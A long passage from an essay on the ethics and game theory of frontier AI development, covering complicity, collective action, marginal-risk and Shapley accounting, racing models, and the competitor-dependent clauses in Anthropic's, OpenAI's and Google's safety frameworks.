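Fanciullo tests the account on Parfit's case of the thirsty men in the desert. Suppose you have a pint of water to give, and the other donors are replaced by a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. You are as confident in the machine as you would have been in the donors. It is still uncertain whether the men will get relief, and they may not get it for lack of water, so Nefsky's conditions seem to hold. Yet your pint looks pointless, because nobody will notice it if the machine releases its water, and one pint shared among ten thousand men will do nothing if it doesn't.

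Nefsky could reply that her third condition requires a shortage of acts, and machines don't act. So Fanciullo replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each holding one pint and just as likely to release it as a donor was to give one. It is hard to see why your pint would help alongside donors but not alongside these machines.

In another variation, the other people are selfish, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may accidentally throw their water into the cart as they fall. Throwing the water by accident is still an act, so under Nefsky's conditions you have as much reason to contribute as you would among altruists. Fanciullo thinks you have less, and suspects that the difference lies in other people's intentions. He tentatively suggests that your reason to contribute depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people join them.

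The single machine is a bigger problem for AI than for most collective harms, because a handful of developers can act together. Suppose four of the five developers will either sign an agreement that cuts their combined steps from 80 to 30, or sign nothing and take all 80. The total will be 50 or 100 if the fifth takes its usual 20 steps, and 30 or 80 if it takes none. The threshold is 60, so the fifth developer's restraint makes no difference in either case, although Nefsky's conditions seem to hold.

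The fifth developer may be able to affect whether the other four sign. It could offer a conditional pause, stopping only if the others stop too. That is close to the willingness Fanciullo has in mind, and it doesn't require the developer to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

### Joining in

Theories of complicity do not require that an individual's contribution had an effect. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden as implicated in the firestorm. On his principle, someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference that person made. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains Kutz's distinction between exclusive authors, who can say "I did it", and inclusive authors, who can say "We did it".

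People often try to exclude themselves from the "we" by describing their jobs narrowly. Kutz gives the example of Miriam, a pacifist whose university research has Defense Department funding and will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Pauer-Studer objects that this depends too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she works in. That is a better test for a company that sincerely believes it is only keeping up with its rivals, because that description is false if the company plans and hires in order to lead.

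The principle fits employees of one company more easily than it fits five rival companies. Rivals don't intend a joint catastrophe, and each would probably be glad if the others stopped. One could loosen the principle so that knowingly contributing to the harm is enough. Wieland and van Oeveren go further and don't require any particular mental state. On their view, people participate in an outcome if they add to the total that causes it, such as the water in the cart or the carbon dioxide in the air.

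Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that participation of this kind is no reason to act. In her example, three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One person puts in five dollars and another ten, which buys three bars. The third has only a quarter, and adding it would buy nothing more. Yet on Wieland and van Oeveren's view, the third person has a moral reason to add it, because doing so makes them a participant.

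Nefsky adds that if giving a useless pint of water counts as participation, so does giving a useless drop, though nobody's thirst would be relieved if everyone gave a drop. Likewise, a developer that skipped only its most trivial step of the year would count as joining the group that is holding back. She doesn't deny that participation can matter morally, but she thinks it can't solve the problem until someone explains how the individual act helps.

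Her other objection concerns cases where the outcome is already settled. Suppose Bill Gates has built a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the water cart whatever anyone gives. On the participation view, people still have just as much reason to add their pints. In a later version of Wieland's view, the reason grows stronger as the outcome becomes more certain, so it is strongest when contributing is useless.

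Nefsky thinks that many who appeal to participation are really trying to explain why anyone should refuse to be a cause of a harm that will happen anyway, which is a different problem. Her example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can take a job in chemical weapons research and knows that somebody else will take it if he doesn't. Many people think George has a strong moral reason to refuse. Nefsky has a similar intuition about Parfit's Harmless Torturers. She thinks the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial even if the full harm is inevitable by the time he acts, whereas Spiekermann would permit him to turn it.

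A developer that is sure of being replaced is in George's position. It has a reason to refuse even though refusing wouldn't help, because taking part would make it complicit. Campaigning for an agreement may justify continuing, but it doesn't remove that reason, since the developer is still taking part.

Complicity is much less useful for comparing developers. If accountability doesn't depend on how much difference each one makes, a developer that takes one step answers for the same catastrophe as a developer that takes twenty. Complicity is more useful for distinguishing roles. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* argues that the companies that run sweatshops are the principals in the injustice and that shoppers are accomplices. By analogy, frontier developers are the principals in the steps they take, and a chipmaker looks more like an accomplice.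 This helps clarify the role of chip sales, which Parfit's principle C7 left unclear.

Lawford-Smith denies that the world's consumers have any obligation as a group, because they have no way of making decisions together. If one consumer said that "we" should stop exploiting the poor, another could fairly ask "what 'we'?" Five AI developers have no way of making decisions together either, but they could set one up.

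### What people can demand of one another

A duty to set up a collective arrangement is central to *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023). A harm is essentially aggregative if it results from many acts that nobody intentionally coordinates and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms traceable to each act. In gentrification, one of Kahn's examples, poorer residents may lose their homes and local shops even though no single affluent newcomer drove them out.

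Kahn, a contractualist, tests a set of moral rules by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it in favour of a better one. People can object that a rule leaves them in danger, burdens them too much or treats them unfairly. Kahn assumes that most people, but not all, will follow the rules.

A rule against every act that sometimes combines with others to do harm would fail this test, because it would forbid affluent people from ever moving to a working-class area. A less demanding rule, drawn from Parfit, would bind only the smallest group who could prevent the harm. Kahn imagines three chemicals that are harmless separately but produce a deadly gas when they mix in a lake. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Parfit's rule would require only the first twenty to stop, but if even one of them ignored it, the gas would still form and kill six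 people. The rule also unfairly puts the whole burden on those twenty. So Kahn prefers a rule based on Nefsky's account, under which all ninety should hold back.

With the threshold at step 60, the smallest group of AI developers who could prevent the harm by stopping is three, since two stopping would still leave exactly sixty steps. Any three of the five would do, and the Parfitian rule doesn't determine which three. If all five share the burden, each can skip nine of its twenty steps, which leaves fifty-five in total. But if one of them ignores the rule and takes all twenty, the total rises to sixty-four. To guard against one defector, the rule would have to ask every developer to skip eleven steps instead of nine.

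Kahn thinks restraint by separate individuals is usually only a stopgap. The more important duty is to collectivise, which means working with others to create or reform an institution that can prevent the harm, and adjusting one's efforts to what the others do. A government can share the burden fairly, choose one rule when several would work, and enforce it so that people who comply needn't worry that their sacrifice is wasted. The AI firms' voluntary accord with the White House lacks such enforcement.

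Under these two duties, a developer may continue while it works in earnest for an agreement, as long as the harm isn't imminent. If the harm is imminent but still avoidable, and an agreement would come too late, the developer must also hold back unless it has a strong reason not to. If the harm is inevitable, the duty of restraint no longer applies. It is hard to decide when harm is imminent, but a company whose chief executive or chief scientist signed the warning in *Pacing the Frontier* can't easily claim that there is plenty of time.

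Kahn wrote about harms with an extremely large number of contributors. Five companies can organise much more easily than millions of drivers, so they have less excuse for not trying. Kahn leaves open whether the duty to organise falls mainly on those who contribute to the harm, those who are able to organise, those who benefit or everyone equally. A leading developer probably belongs to all of these groups, while a small one has contributed less and has less influence. More of the work would therefore fall to the leader, unless everyone shares the duty equally.

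### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist can object that all these accounts are unnecessary when restraint might lower the risk, because Kagan's argument already supplies a reason for it. When restraint can't lower the risk, the consequentialist can say the accounts are wrong, because restraint then gives up benefits without preventing any harm. Parfit's rescue case supports this objection, since a fifth rescuer whom the group doesn't need should save somebody else. Similarly, a developer that gave up a medically valuable system to avoid complicity in a catastrophe it couldn't affect would fail patients without protecting anyone.

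That is a strong argument against letting complicity outweigh real benefits, but complicity may still matter when a developer would lose only profit by holding back.

The claim that the other accounts are unnecessary is weaker, as *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) shows. Even if small acts generally carry some expected harm, an act that somebody else would otherwise perform may carry none. George's chemical research may do great damage, but if another scientist would do the same work, his taking the job makes no expected difference. Consequentialists who judge acts one at a time then can't condemn him for taking it. The many people who want to condemn his choice still need another account or a revised theory.

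When one party holds back, others usually make up only part of the difference. Venkatesh notes that under tradable carbon permits, a household that cuts its emissions leaves more permits for other people, so cutting a tonne probably lowers the total by less than a tonne. If rivals made up three quarters of a skipped AI step, skipping it would reduce the risk by 0.025 percentage points instead of 0.1. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still prevent two million expected deaths.

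Venkatesh is sympathetic to consequentialism but thinks it may need a more collective and political answer to such cases. He cites the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better loses business to a harsher competitor, so workers gain nothing overall. Kahn reaches a similar conclusion. If rivals would undo one developer's restraint, that developer has more reason to work for rules that bind them all.

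## How much of the risk belongs to one developer

If rivals would partly undo a developer's restraint, it seems natural to judge the developer only by the risk it adds to what others have already created. This is its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the developer and the risk without it, given what everyone else is doing. AI companies use the same idea to judge single models. For instance, before releasing a model that could help with cyberattacks, a company can ask how much easier attacks would become for people who already have every other model on the market.

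Marginal risk is sometimes the right comparison. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, another such release gives attackers little they didn't already have. But companies go wrong when they use marginal risk to decide how much danger is acceptable, because a small addition can be part of a very large total.

### Small steps and many developers

Suppose a company allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A model that would add a full point fails this test. But the company could instead release ten intermediate models over the same period, each adding 0.1 points. All ten would pass, and the total risk would rise by just as much. A company can therefore make the marginal risk of each release as low as it likes by taking smaller steps, without slowing down.

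Critics of marginal risk have suggested that limiting how fast a company adds risk would make more sense than limiting each model. Even a limit on speed fails if every company gets its own allowance. If ten companies each add one point of risk a month, the total rises by ten points, although each company can say it added only one. To keep the industry to one point a month, each of the ten would have to stay within a tenth of a point, so somebody has to set the total and divide it up.

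Dividing the total risk among frontier developers still leaves each with a large share, because there are only three to ten of them, depending on who counts as one. If the total were a 10 percent chance of human extinction, an equal share for each of five developers would be 2 percent, which few people would call acceptable.

The same critics compare AI developers with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They argue that a lab with security so poor that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic can't excuse itself by pointing out that another lab is equally careless. The arithmetic supports them. One such lab has an 11.4 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4 percent chance between them. Closing one of the two therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only lab.

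So the lab would be at fault under a correct marginal analysis too. The comparison weakens the excuse that everyone else is careless, but it doesn't show that marginal risk is the wrong thing to measure. The argument against measuring marginal risk is stronger when the danger is so great that the developers' contributions overlap.

### Three developers and a likely catastrophe

In an example with deliberately extreme numbers, each of three developers independently has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Each has only a 10 percent chance of having made its system safe enough not to kill everyone by the time it is built. The first such system decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop dangerous ones from appearing later and an unsafe one would leave nobody alive to build another. The three developers are equally likely to be first.

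With *n* developers, the chance that nobody builds such a system is 0.2 multiplied by itself *n* times. The risk of catastrophe is therefore:

*R*(*n*) = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that dropping out alone would lower the risk by just 2.88 points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, out of a total of 89.28. The other 80.64 points are attributed to no one, because each developer leaves out the risk that the other two would have created anyway.

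If two developers drop out together, the risk falls by 17.28 points, and if all three do, it falls by the full 89.28. This is a good argument for a joint agreement, but an agreement that left out one developer would prevent less than a fifth of the risk.

Smaller risks overlap much less. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. Removing any one developer lowers the total by 1.84 percentage points, and the five reductions, each calculated separately, add up to 9.2 points, nearly the whole risk. A company that believes its marginal risk is tiny because disaster is likely anyway has therefore accepted a very bleak view of its industry. If it thinks disaster is unlikely and the developers' risks are mostly independent, it can't also claim that its own contribution hardly matters.

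The extreme numbers also change what a selfish developer would want. A developer with no rivals would have a strong selfish reason to stop, because going ahead would carry a 72 percent risk of killing everyone, including its own staff. Once two others are going ahead, stopping barely improves its chances of survival. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer might gladly stop if it could be sure the others would too.

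### Dividing the whole risk

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is one way to divide the total risk among developers so that their shares add up to the total. Suppose the developers join the race one at a time, each adding some amount of risk when it joins. A developer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining.

Three developers can join in six orders, and each developer comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. In the example, its share is therefore:

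(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points

The three shares add up to 89.28, as they should. This method always gives identical developers equal shares, and it gives a share of zero to a developer that never changes the risk, no matter who else has joined.

Dropping out lowers the risk by the marginal figure of 2.88 points, even though the developer's Shapley share is 29.76 points, about ten times as much. Treating the share as the effect of dropping out would repeat the mistake in Parfit's rescue case, where an equal split credits the unneeded fifth rescuer with five lives. The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer should take its next step. It is better suited to questions about fairness, such as how three developers should split the cost of joint safety research or of compensating people they have harmed.

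### Shared causes and delayed harm

So far, the developers' risks have been independent, like separate rolls of a die. But real developers use similar methods, so if one company's approach to safety has a hidden flaw, the others' may well have it too. The table below uses the same five developers, each with a risk of about 2 percent, and varies how much of that risk comes from a shared cause.

| Where each developer's risk comes from | Total risk | Saved if one drops out |
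|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 9.6% | 1.84 points |
| Half separate, half shared | 5.9% | 0.95 points |
| One shared cause | 2% | none |

In the last row, either the technology is safe and nobody causes a catastrophe, or it isn't and any one of the five developers would be enough to cause one. If one developer withdraws, the risk stays the same, but if all five withdraw, the whole 2 percent is removed. Shared causes strengthen the excuse about marginal risk. They also make it harder for a company to argue that it is much safer than its rivals, because its extra precautions may not help if the main danger lies in the methods they all use.

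In the example of the three developers, it makes no difference whether their alignment failures are correlated, because only the first system counts. It can matter whether their abilities to build the dangerous system are correlated. Suppose the 80 percent is a fact about the technology, so that either all three can build the system or none can. The risk is then 72 percent whether there are one, two or three developers. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, but its Shapley share is 24 percentage points.

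These calculations also ignore timing. Suppose all three developers are certain to build the dangerous system, each at a random moment in the next twelve years. On average, the first system arrives after three years. If one developer drops out, it arrives after four. Dropping out therefore delays the first system by an average of one year, but the developer's contribution counts as zero if we consider only whether the harm would happen anyway.

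That year may be worth a lot. If the chance of alignment is 10 percent now and safety researchers can raise it by 5 points a year, the extra year raises the average chance when the first system arrives from 25 to 30 percent, so the risk falls from 75 to 70 percent. If safety research makes no progress, perhaps because researchers can learn little without the more capable systems, dropping out only postpones the catastrophe, though billions of people still get another year of life.

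### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its safety policy around the actions of its rivals. It had first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, and Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

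Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the result depends on many parties and none can secure it alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

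Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to its rivals, but also to a lack of government action and a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need were also beyond any single company. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would also have struggled with these problems. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

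Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that their models would not make even a well-funded team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

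In an appendix, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The company has found this threshold hard to define.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
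| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for about what it cost the competitor, or less | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily delay anything |

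The table leaves out a very plausible situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. Its first commitment doesn't apply because no company has a significant lead, and its second doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make a strong safety argument. Uncertainty also releases Anthropic from both commitments, because they require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

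The company has also set itself rules for justifying its decisions by marginal risk. If it judges that the absolute risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because others pose similar dangers, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how that comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to push for regulation. If the argument played a major part in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

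These rules make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small addition, but they don't limit how many small additions the company may make, or how quickly. The policy also defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, which excludes the possibility that Anthropic's behaviour affects what its rivals do. Anthropic's policy page of 2 December still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

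### The clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but on narrower terms. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area of capability only if:

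- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents a simple downward spiral. Two companies with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. They could, however, both lower their safety standards to just above those of a third company that doesn't care about safety. The first condition should stop them if the extra danger is large, but a series of small adjustments could increase the risk substantially even if no single adjustment did so "meaningfully".

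*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of this framework was on the way. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, from April, was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). In it, Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant organisation adopts them. This is true of safeguards on a model that rivals have already matched, but less true of those on the world's most capable model, because someone who can't steal or misuse that model can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

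When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google also recommends particular levels of security against theft, but it may accept a different level, for example if its protections match or exceed those on comparable models.

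Matching other companies' security is a weaker condition than OpenAI's, which requires the company to stay ahead of the rival it is responding to. If several companies each match the others, they can all meet the condition with equally poor security. Google is stricter about models that have accelerated or automated AI research. Its conditions for acceptable deployment safeguards on those models don't mention what other models can do, although it can still choose to match other companies' security.

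### Whether the least careful developer would set the pace

Anthropic's argument is strongest when a developer is much safer than its rivals. Suppose one of the three developers in the earlier example has a 50 percent chance of aligning its system, while the other two still have 10 percent. If all three take part, the risk is about 76 percent. If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 86.4 percent, because the first system, if anyone builds one, will come from a careless developer. The careful developer's marginal risk is therefore negative, meaning its participation makes the world safer.

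A smaller safety advantage would also be enough. With these numbers, the careful developer lowers the risk by taking part as long as its chance of alignment is above about 19 percent. Its Shapley share is still positive, at about 8 points, because the Shapley method also includes the orders in which the careful developer joins first and creates a risk where there was none. The marginal figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to withdraw while two careless rivals carry on.

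But the calculation assumes that the rivals would be just as likely to succeed without the careful developer. If its discoveries and the pressure it creates have instead raised each rival's chance of building the system from 50 to 80 percent, the risk without it would have been only 67.5 percent, and its participation has added more than 8 points. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field makes this a serious possibility. A company that justifies taking part by being more careful therefore has to show both that it is safer and that it doesn't speed up its rivals too much. It also has to be right that it is the careful one, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself.

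The critics' strongest argument concerns what would happen if all five developers were roughly level and copied Anthropic's appendix. If all of them could make strong safety arguments, each would have to keep up with the others on safety. If none could, none would have to delay, and all five could move forward while each pointed to the other four. The commitments help preserve a safe situation once the industry has reached one, but they don't oblige anyone to make the first move towards it. The rule about matching a competitor's better safeguards could gradually improve matters, but it applies only after some company has adopted them, and it doesn't oblige the others to delay while they catch up.

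A company can still choose to move first. Anthropic states in its policy that it may pause in circumstances its commitments don't cover, and that it would strongly consider doing so. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, but it is more than a purely marginal argument would require. Rivals deciding whether to follow also have to consider how long the pause will last, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

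## Why competition pushes each developer to take the next step

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to get ahead. Most formal work on this incentive problem uses one-shot models, in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Three quantities describe the teams:

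- Ability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is each team's own choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Hostility, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing to another.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

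If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, all the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this ignorance as close to the real situation in 2013, because AI organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of *d* × *s* × *e*/µ. It also has a cost, because if the team would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous by *d*. That costs *d*/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when:

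*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If all the teams started at complete safety, a team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.002. At a safety level of 0.4, the same cut would gain only 0.002, equal to the loss, because winning is worth less when it will probably end in disaster.

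In this example, each team's last safety cut of 0.01 raised the chance of disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. Each team made the cut anyway to improve its chance of winning, but because all five did so, none gained an advantage. Each still has a one in five chance of winning, as it would if all five had been completely safe, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, depending on what the teams know.

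| | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 33 percent with three, 50 percent with four and 60 percent with five. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it.

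The risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. When each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take fewer precautions to compensate for being behind. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with an ability of 2 chooses complete safety, while a team with an ability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. When everyone's ability is public, safety depends on the gap between the best two teams. At *e* = 1, the second team drops all its precautions, and the leader takes only as many as it can without losing its lead. If its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

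Both results have exceptions. If hostility and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If each team knows only its own ability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. For instance, with µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Nobody can measure µ for real AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The most questionable input is hostility, *e*. At *e* = 1, a company would be as unhappy about a rival's safe and successful system as about a disaster that might kill its own staff. That is hard to believe of most companies but easier to believe of hostile governments, and Amodei's warning about handing AI to authoritarian powers amounts to an argument that *e* is high. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, halving *e* cuts the five-team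 risk from 60 to 20 percent, and at *e* = 0 the risk is zero.

### Why the usual pressures may be too weak

Drug companies also profit from being early to market, yet they don't generally abandon safety to do it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed this to customers, courts and regulators, who together make safety failures expensive. They doubted that these pressures were strong enough in AI.

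Customers can pay more for a safer product only if they can tell which one is safer, and with complex AI systems they mostly can't. Waiting for accidents to show them is a bad plan when an accident could be irreversible. Developers and regulators may also misjudge the danger, and regulators have to keep up with a fast-moving technology and with companies that can relocate. Many of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders, and some may not have been born yet. Liability law makes a company pay for the damage it causes, but a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer has, or destroy the courts that would enforce the judgment.

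Despite some progress since 2019, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists much the same market failures. It notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

Askell and colleagues conclude that responsible development may be a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, and they can still compete on everything else. Some collective action problems don't need solving. A price war, for example, hurts the companies in it but benefits their customers. But a race to cut safety leaves both the companies and the public worse off.

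Their five factors in favour of cooperation correspond to the parts of a two-player game. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer should pace if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will too. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of changing one part of the game at a time.

| Factor | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer becomes surer that its rival will pace | 50%, but easier to reach |
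| Shared upside | Both pacing is worth 4 instead of 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a rival that paces is worth 1 instead of 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both racing is worth 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

The factors reinforce one another, since a company that has more to gain from cooperating is also easier to trust. Fines for unsafe releases would reduce the advantage of racing. In 2018, OpenAI took a different approach and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. That would reassure a careful rival in the lead, but not one that had fallen behind by being careful.

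This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competing firms may release too early to get a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back so that rivals do the risky experimenting for them. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks, which looks much more like rushing to be first than holding back.

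### Luck, secrecy and falling behind

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

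Here *k* is a state's ability minus its safety, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 in *k* has a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of both sides' abilities makes the race more dangerous. When abilities are public, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but states that turn out to be close cut corners drastically. In the main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65 percent chance of winning. Keeping rivals uninformed is therefore not a safe rule for AI policy, because its effect depends on how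 reliably a small lead turns into victory, which nobody knows for AI.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, while it had 40. The example shows how a false belief about being behind can speed up a race, but it doesn't test the model because it was chosen as an illustration.

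In another version of the model, the loser can cause a disaster too. This is closer to AI, where any developer's training run could go wrong. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it chooses less safety. If hostility is at its maximum, if neither side knows its own or its rival's ability, and if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, safety can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered.

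*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait. In each period, a state can use the technology now, use a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off while it learns more. A state that is far behind usually waits, because taking a risk would hardly improve its chances. The danger comes from a state that is somewhat behind but still capable, and very hostile to the leader. Such a state can win only by compromising on safety, so the risk of disaster may fall if it catches up. This qualifies the earlier finding that a close race is the most dangerous kind.

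Their other main finding is that safety research can sometimes raise the overall risk. In one example with low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Slightly above 17 percent, the state that is behind may hold back. Research that lowers the chance to just below 17 percent can therefore increase the overall risk, because both states then use their most powerful version. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help, so the finding is a reason to combine safety research with restraint, not to do less of it.

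### A prize that may not be worth winning

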